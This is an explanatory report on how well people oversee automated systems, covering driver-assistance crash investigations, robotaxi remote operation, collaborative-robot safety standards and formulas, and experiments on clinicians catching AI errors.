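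The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, judged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software with more prominent warnings. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a death in a 2019 Autopilot crash.

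### A camera can be fooled too

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, so Ford uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. This checks attention more directly than measuring torque on the steering wheel, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed that it has gaps. According to the NTSB's final findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Ford Mustang Mach-E in each crash ran into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand.

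In San Antonio, Texas, the driver repeatedly looked at the car's central screen and only briefly at the road. Ford's system gave a warning if a driver looked away for too long, but even a short glance at the road reset the timer. Suppose the limit is five seconds (an illustrative figure). A driver who alternates between looking at the screen for four seconds and at the road for half a second is looking away 89% of the time and never receives a warning. At the speed of the San Antonio car, the driver would travel about 440 feet during each four-second look. The NTSB wants monitoring systems to assess the pattern of glances over a longer period.

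The Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, revealed a different flaw. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it. The driver was also impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB also faulted Ford for allowing such speeds while the automation was engaged. Speeding could be easier to fix than inattention, because a carmaker can prevent the automation from driving that fast whether or not the driver is alert.

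Both hazards were difficult even for people who were driving. In each case a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicles at the last moment, and in Philadelphia the driver of that car lost control and hit a barrier. The NTSB also found that both situations were probably beyond the capabilities of the Fords' emergency braking. So the drivers were the only real protection against a collision, but the car made it easy for them to stop paying attention. Newsday reported Ford's position that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous, which is true, and that the car monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, which the NTSB's tests give good reason to doubt.

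### The open investigations of Full Self-Driving

Federal scrutiny of Tesla has since moved on to FSD. One investigation concerns fog, sun glare and dust, which can blind the cameras the system depends on. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency was examining nine crashes. That month it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says this step means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant defect.

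Tesla's software is meant to detect when its cameras have poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's investigation found evidence that the warning sometimes came too late or not at all. A driver who has learned to wait for the warning may take its absence as a sign that everything is fine, which is an error of omission.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott) reports that it covers 2.9 million vehicles and that complaints had reached 62 by that December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, while many of the drivers involved told regulators that they had no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both statements can be true, because drivers who have been told to stay ready still don't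 know at which junction the car will make a mistake.

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal US crashes in federal records in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). That does not establish that the automation caused the crashes, and redactions in the public files make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did.

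### Remote drivers and remote assistants

Robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat still get stuck, and companies help them in two ways. A remote operator drives the car from a distance using its cameras. A remote assistant answers questions or suggests a route while the car's software keeps driving.

Tesla uses remote operators. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an October 2026 count by Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, of five collisions that followed a remote takeover:

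- July 2025, Austin: the car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- January 2026, Austin: it hit a construction barrier at 9 mph.
- May 2026, Houston: it hit a tree stump at 2 mph.
- August 2026, Dallas: it hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph.
- August 2026, Austin: it hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

The first two cars also carried a safety monitor. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor in the July 2025 case had asked for help, and the remote operator then sped up and drove into the fence. In its filing on the Houston crash, Tesla described the stump as "hidden". Electrek (2026) quotes Tesla's account that the car entered a grassy slope while receiving remote support out of a dead-end road. These operators took over where the software had already failed, with only a camera view of the surroundings. Bainbridge's point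 that automation leaves people the hard part of the job applies here, although low speeds kept the consequences small.

All five collisions come from reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA, but searching the agency's data by driver type could miss two of them. Electrek found that Tesla first entered the driver type as "remote" for the Houston crash, then did so again for the two August crashes. The two earlier crashes can be identified only from the written descriptions, which Tesla had redacted until May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. The count was still five on 24 November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla.

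Five is therefore best read as a minimum. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was investigating numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA also leaves reports out of its public charts when the latest version lists the type of automation as unknown. The five collisions make up about 14% of the 36 robotaxi incidents Tesla had reported by October, but Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky a takeover is.

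Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says it works differently. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, which UA.News summarises, Waymo said that its remote staff give the car recommendations that it can accept or reject. It described one exception, a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with fixed steering angles, and said it had used this tool only in training. This is the company's own account. The arrangement makes a delay in the video link less dangerous, because the car itself remains responsible for not hitting anything, but an assistant can still give bad advice and the car may accept it.

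The distinction will matter more as manual controls disappear. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot grab the wheel if the software or a remote operator makes a mistake. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the vehicle as meeting federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By mid-November the Cybercab had been in eight crashes, according to an Electrek count cited in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The count is weak evidence about safety without the distance travelled and the circumstances of the crashes.

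### Cruise and the people who knew

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a routine manoeuvre to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

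A person in the driver's seat might have stayed put after feeling the impact, or got out to look. Cruise had nobody in the car, and the software moved it again without waiting for a remote assistant's approval. The car needed to locate the pedestrian before moving at all, even though pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision.

Cruise did further damage by failing to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. In several of those meetings, staff tried to show the dragging by playing the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. The law firm attributed these failures mainly to poor leadership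 and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and found no evidence that staff had set out to deceive them at the meetings.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later. Better sensors would not have helped regulators get the information they needed, because Cruise's employees had learned it within hours.

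### How often do driverless cars injure people?

The best published injury figures are for Waymo's cars, and Waymo's own researchers calculated them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) uses crash reports filed with NHTSA up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, on similar types of road and in similar types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

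Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Based on claims from the same areas, human drivers would have had about 26 over that distance. Insurers have their own reasons to get such numbers right, though Waymo took part in this study too.

These results are fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. They are much weaker evidence about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect fewer than one in 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the baseline includes people who were drunk or texting. The figures don't apply to Cruise or Tesla, whose cars use different software.

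Outsiders have only crude crash counts for Tesla's robotaxis. In *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, Jacobs calculated in late 2025 that they had one reported crash per 62,500 miles, compared with one per 98,600 for Waymo. These figures include minor contact and crashes that other drivers caused. Tesla's figure is also based on only four crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 24,000 miles to one per 230,000. The comparison therefore does not show which fleet is safer. However, Tesla's figure measures the joint performance of the car and a human safety monitor on board, while Waymo's cars had no one on board to take over.

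The same problem affects claims about owner-supervised FSD. Tesla says cars using it have one ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Motorhead objects that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven, and that Tesla's method understates them. A shift towards city streets, which rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year, may explain some of that growth. Even a perfect count of crashes would depend on both the software's mistakes and the drivers' success in correcting them. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

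## How are people kept safe when they share a workspace with robots?

Safety around factory robots mostly depends on the machine slowing or stopping whether or not anybody is paying attention, whereas a driver supervising an automated car is supposed to notice danger and act. For decades this usually meant a fence, with a gate that stopped the robot when someone opened it. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms that can work near people without a fence. One might tighten screws on an engine block while a worker does another job on the same block.

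The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition named several ways for people and robots to share a space but gave few details. A separate document, ISO/TS 15066, supplied the details in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own.

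The 2025 revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so the company installing it has to assess the tool, the workpiece and the program together.

### Limiting the force of contact

One safeguard allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. ISO/TS 15066 lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. It distinguishes clamping, which traps the body part, from an impact after which the body part can recoil.

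Engineers then need to convert a force limit into a speed limit. The method in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the body region as a spring with stiffness k. If F is the maximum force, the spring can absorb an energy of F²/2k. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed and μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_r, with that of the body region, m_h:

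μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(kμ)

With an illustrative force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the person, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg. The robot may then move at up to about 0.34 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

Real speed limits can be much lower, because a hard or narrow tool concentrates the pressure. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured contact forces for a screw-driving robot. They limited it to 50 millimetres per second where it might hit someone's head and 200 where it might hit a thigh, although it could otherwise move at 1,600. The 2025 standard requires installers to take such measurements, even for robots sold as "safe".

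### Keeping a distance

The other safeguard prevents contact with a moving robot. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops as they approach. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common version with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when they enter the yellow zone, and stops when they reach the red zone.

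The size of the stop zone depends on the protective separation distance, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes as the "shortest permissible distance" between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot. The formula is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

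Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption when nothing measures their speed. The robot approaches at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.2 metres. The last column shows the same robot with a vision system that is 0.3 seconds slower.

| Term | Original system (m) | Slower vision system (m) |
|---|---|---|
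| Person's travel, S_h | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 |
| Robot's travel before reacting, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 |
| Stopping distance, S_s | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separation distance, S_p | 1.30 | 2.08 |

The delay adds 0.78 metres because the person and the robot keep moving towards each other during it. Most of the original distance also comes from the person's movement, so halving the robot's speed would help less than might be expected.

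Published examples can give much shorter distances than this. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a widely used cobot. But the calculation leaves out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about where the person is, and assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds. It also assumes that the arm can stop from 5 m/s in a tenth of a second over 5 centimetres, although an arm that slowed steadily would travel 25 centimetres in that time.

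The formula is cautious, which reduces production. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a little over four hours of pick-and-place work near a moving person. A robot that followed the usual distance rule and never left its path ran at an average of 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps, while one that could swerve around the person completed 994. But its swerves were sometimes large, which reduced the predictability that teamwork needs and could lead the robot to hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. The researchers' preferred controller limits how far the robot may stray and slows it along the path, which cut the average deviation by 63%.

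Both new controllers predict how close the person would come if the robot braked immediately, assuming that the person's measured acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. That assumption fails if someone trips or lunges, and the researchers rely on the fixed safety margin (0.25 metres in their tests) to cover the difference.

### When robots have killed people

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box*. The robot was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. Its arm grabbed him and crushed him against a conveyor belt.

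The Korea Times (2023) relayed an early report that the robot had apparently mistaken the man for a box. A police official rejected this explanation in an Associated Press story by Kim, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. The official said that the robot's sensors detected boxes and that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the arm. Police thought human error was more likely than a machine fault but were still looking for defects.

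If the official was right, the sensor worked as designed, and the more useful question is why the arm could move while somebody stood within its reach.

Kim mentions two other South Korean accidents. In March 2023, a robot at a car parts factory in Gunsan seriously injured a worker who was examining it. In 2022, a robot beside a conveyor belt crushed a worker to death at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* appears to cover the same death. It reports that prosecutors blamed the worker's own negligence and found too little evidence to charge the dairy's chief executive under a law on serious workplace accidents.

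The victims in Goseong and Gunsan were both inspecting the robot. Faster or more reliable sensors and a larger separation distance help when a safety sensor misses someone or reacts too late. They do much less to protect a technician who has gone inside the guarded area for an inspection and may have switched the safeguards off to watch the machine run.

The best protection during maintenance is to cut the power and lock it off, but some faults only show up when the robot moves. For that work, manufacturers offer a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a three-position switch, which lets the robot move only while the technician holds it halfway down. The robot stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch in panic. Neither protection works if the technician leaves the robot in its normal production mode. The 2025 standard expands the list of tasks that installers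 must consider from 10 to 22, covering everything from commissioning to disposal.

### Injuries without a collision

Robots can also make a workplace more dangerous without touching anyone. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves across a floor closed to people and bring them to workers at fixed stations. The workers no longer walk miles between shelves, but they lift and reach more often.

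The journalist Will Evans obtained Amazon's internal injury records for 2016 to 2019, covering about 150 warehouses. His article *How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (Reveal, 2020) reported that serious injuries were about 50% more common at sites with robots. Workers who had once picked around 100 items an hour were expected to pick as many as 400. Amazon denied that it had a safety crisis and said it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other companies. It later published figures for 2022 showing 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked at its robotic sites than at the others.

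*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, may explain part of the disagreement. It found that severe injuries were about 40% lower at Amazon's robotic warehouses, while less severe ones were 77% higher. We would expect roughly this pattern if robots took over the heavy and hazardous movement and left people with faster, more repetitive work. Robotic sites may also differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of pace.

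In December 2024, staff of a US Senate committee described more direct evidence, an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria that had linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found the analysis unsound. Outsiders would need the data from both the study and the review to settle the matter. In any case, a person can develop a back injury while working beside a robot that meets every force and distance limit in ISO 10218.

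### Learned perception

A laser scanner slows a robot when anything enters the scanner's field, whether a person or a trolley. Software that recognises people in camera images can save time by ignoring the trolley, but it can also fail to recognise a person, in which case the robot gets no signal to slow down.

Bricher and Müller tested four such methods and found delays of 305 to 812 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. They left out the robot's stopping distance because their robot was meant to slow down for contact, not stop. The software and graphics card were already several years old, so current equipment should be quicker.

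Missed detections are harder to fix with a faster computer. The simplest method failed to detect people in certain poses, and estimating the positions of individual joints worked badly when something partly hid the body. Misidentifying a head as a thigh could also let the robot move at four times the permitted speed and hit with 16 times the permitted energy.

Even so, the best method finished the screwdriving job in 22.8 seconds, compared with 27.0 for a laser scanner and 35.1 for a robot that always moved at its slowest speed. The tests involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller say their system is not certified for safety. Certification would require evidence about the longest possible delay and the rate of dangerous failures. The delay is relatively easy to measure, but a failure rate measured in one factory may not apply in another with different lighting or clothing. However,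 Parma and colleagues report that sensors certified to track people in real time are now reaching the market.

### Humanoid robots

Both safeguards can work even when the robot's movements vary. The distance rule works for an improvised movement as long as engineers know the robot's top speed and how quickly it can stop. A separate controller can therefore override commands from a learned one. Parma and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same mathematical technique to correct unsafe learned behaviour.

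The controller brakes as hard as possible when it cannot find a safe command. That makes sense for an arm bolted to a ceiling, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and may fall on someone if it freezes mid-stride. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit a person more than a metre away by toppling over, so its stopping distance has to include the fall.

The 2025 standard excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, and it also excludes any use where the public has access (ISO, 2025). ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

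It is also hard to assess safety for each application when the robot is a general-purpose humanoid. An installer can measure the contact forces of a screwdriver at a dozen points on a known path. But if the robot picks up a box in the morning and a knife in the afternoon, both the application and the forces change.

Robots could help identify hazards themselves. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to expand a robot's list of what could happen in settings such as a household or a lunar habitat. Repeated rounds of questioning improved the robot's plans, but ChatGPT often had trouble suggesting usable changes, and a researcher had to narrow its suggestions to between two and five at a time. A longer list of hazards could help an installer decide what to test, but it can't replace a measured limit on how hard the robot can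 hit someone.

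## Do professionals notice when the AI is wrong?

Speed limits and separation distances protect factory workers even when they aren't paying attention. Nurses and doctors who receive advice from an AI have no such barrier, so whether a wrong output reaches the patient depends on whether they accept it. Researchers can test whether people catch these errors by showing them outputs known to be wrong and comparing their judgments with those made without the outputs. Most of these experiments come from medicine.

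### An early-warning tool in intensive care

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published one of the largest in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each of them reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's contribution took one of four forms:

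- no help
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations on the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- the percentage and the annotations together

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), three researchers report their study of how well participants judged which patients were heading for an emergency. Good judgment meant high concern for those patients and low concern for the rest. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

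These percentages express the change in participants' concern relative to how well they told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They are not the share of patients misjudged. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for non-emergencies (illustrative figures), a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction moves their concern 3 points in the wrong direction, the loss is 100%, and they rate an emergency as they would normally rate a non-emergency. Both ranges describe the AI at its best and worst, so a nurse should expect neither in a typical case.

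Participants working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so the two should have worked well together. But participants got those same cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction. Radpour's optimistic arithmetic assumes that a person's misses and an AI's misses are independent, and this result undermines that assumption. The misses may be independent when each works alone, but not once the person can see the AI's answer. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggests that participants deferred to the AI because they could not tell good predictions from bad ones, not because they were lazy.

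Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. The testers pick a range of challenging cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They measure how people perform on each with and without the AI, and report how human performance changes as the AI's gets worse, instead of a single average. An average can hide a lot. If an AI improved judgment by 60% in 95 cases out of 100 and worsened it by 110% in the other five, the average would be

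0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = 51.5,

a gain of 51.5%, and nobody looking at that number would suspect the five.

The method's developers admit that it is slow and expensive, and most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. They also write that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. A study with 12 licensed nurses is poor evidence for this claim, though it may be true.

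### An AI that breaks down

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

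Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

Participants sometimes overruled the AI even though they failed to notice its decline. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so 58% accuracy means that participants overruled it 58% of the time. That is far better than the zero they would have scored by always following the AI, but not much better than chance.

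Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through themselves so that the AI's answer updates their judgment instead of replacing it. It did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the people who judged first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval for that gap of about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it.

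These participants had also not become worse at hearing murmurs. The accuracy of their first, unaided answers held steady across the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's answers. Yet their confidence in their first answers dropped. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. They call this explanation tentative, and it should be treated that way, because across the whole sample self-confidence and trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount (0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales).

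The paper proposes two possible standards for human oversight: a person working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed one of these standards in every block. At first they scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always following its answers. Later they would have done better without the AI.

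### Wrong suggestions on scans

Radiologists had shown a similar weakness three years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which built up its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

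| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists turned down many good suggestions as well as some bad ones, although reviews often cite these figures as proof of blind deference. Complete deference would have produced 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. If the rates in the table apply to all 40 test images, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time overall and the very experienced about 71%, while the imaginary AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

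The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the difference between the columns may be help from the right suggestions. A fairer measure requires people to read the same scans with and without the AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did this with nine readers. When the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The false alarms therefore added about 12 suspicious ratings to the 11 these readers gave without the AI. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable both times.

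Some researchers don't use this baseline. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. A similar rule would attribute all 23 suspicious ratings in the aneurysm study to the AI.

Professionals who change their minds after seeing an AI's output aren't always showing bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees sometimes revised a mammogram rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

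All of these errors involve a suggestion that the reader can see and question. Errors of omission, where the AI fails to flag a problem, may be worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them, a miss rate of 61%. In Radpour's example, a miss rate of about 60% on such cases is enough to cancel nearly all the benefit of adding the AI. The study was small and its cases contained far more AI errors than usual, so the result points to a risk but doesn't estimate the miss rate in real clinics.

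When professionals miss an AI's errors, it is partly because of how people treat advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice hurt their accuracy about equally in both cases.

### Language models as advisers

Checking a language model's advice can take as much reasoning as solving the case, because the model gives a conclusion in fluent prose instead of marking a spot on an image. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone. They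 may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

Later trials were more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a second trial by Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that an AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician did. Neither trial found that physicians with AI clearly outperformed the AI alone.

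Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Some could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious mistakes, planted by the researchers, in three of six cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than colleagues who could consult the unaltered model. The training did not prevent the mistakes from impairing their reasoning, but because everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect.

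*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's real mistakes instead of planted ones. The 46 participants worked in dermatology, and all but three had finished specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

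That is a good result, but the study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians would have scored higher by copying it. They lost these points through disbelief more than through deference:

| First answer and CORA's answer | What the physician did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted the right answer | 110 of 171 |
| | Did not adopt it | 61 of 171 |
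| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 31 of 48 |
| | Gave it up | 17 of 48 |

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same habit of rejecting accurate advice in favour of a first impression, and reports that some critics therefore argue a human reviewer adds noise when the AI is consistently better. But Chanda and colleagues consider the opposite mistake, giving up a correct answer, more dangerous, and it is also a harm that the AI introduces. These physicians had all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, as in cognitive forcing, and they still gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show whether judging first helped.

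### Person, AI, or both?

Studies often find that people do better with an AI than without one, but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

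| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
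| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The same experiments can look like a success in the first row and a failure in the second because the second row compares the pair with the better of the person and the AI, which is a demanding standard. For example, an AI that scores 90% can raise a person's score from 70% to 85%, but the pair still scores 5 points lower than the AI alone.

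The clearest condition for a pair to outperform both the person and the AI alone was that the person was better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and equally accurate AIs. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When it was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review adds the least accuracy where the AI is strongest, and there will be more such tasks as models improve.

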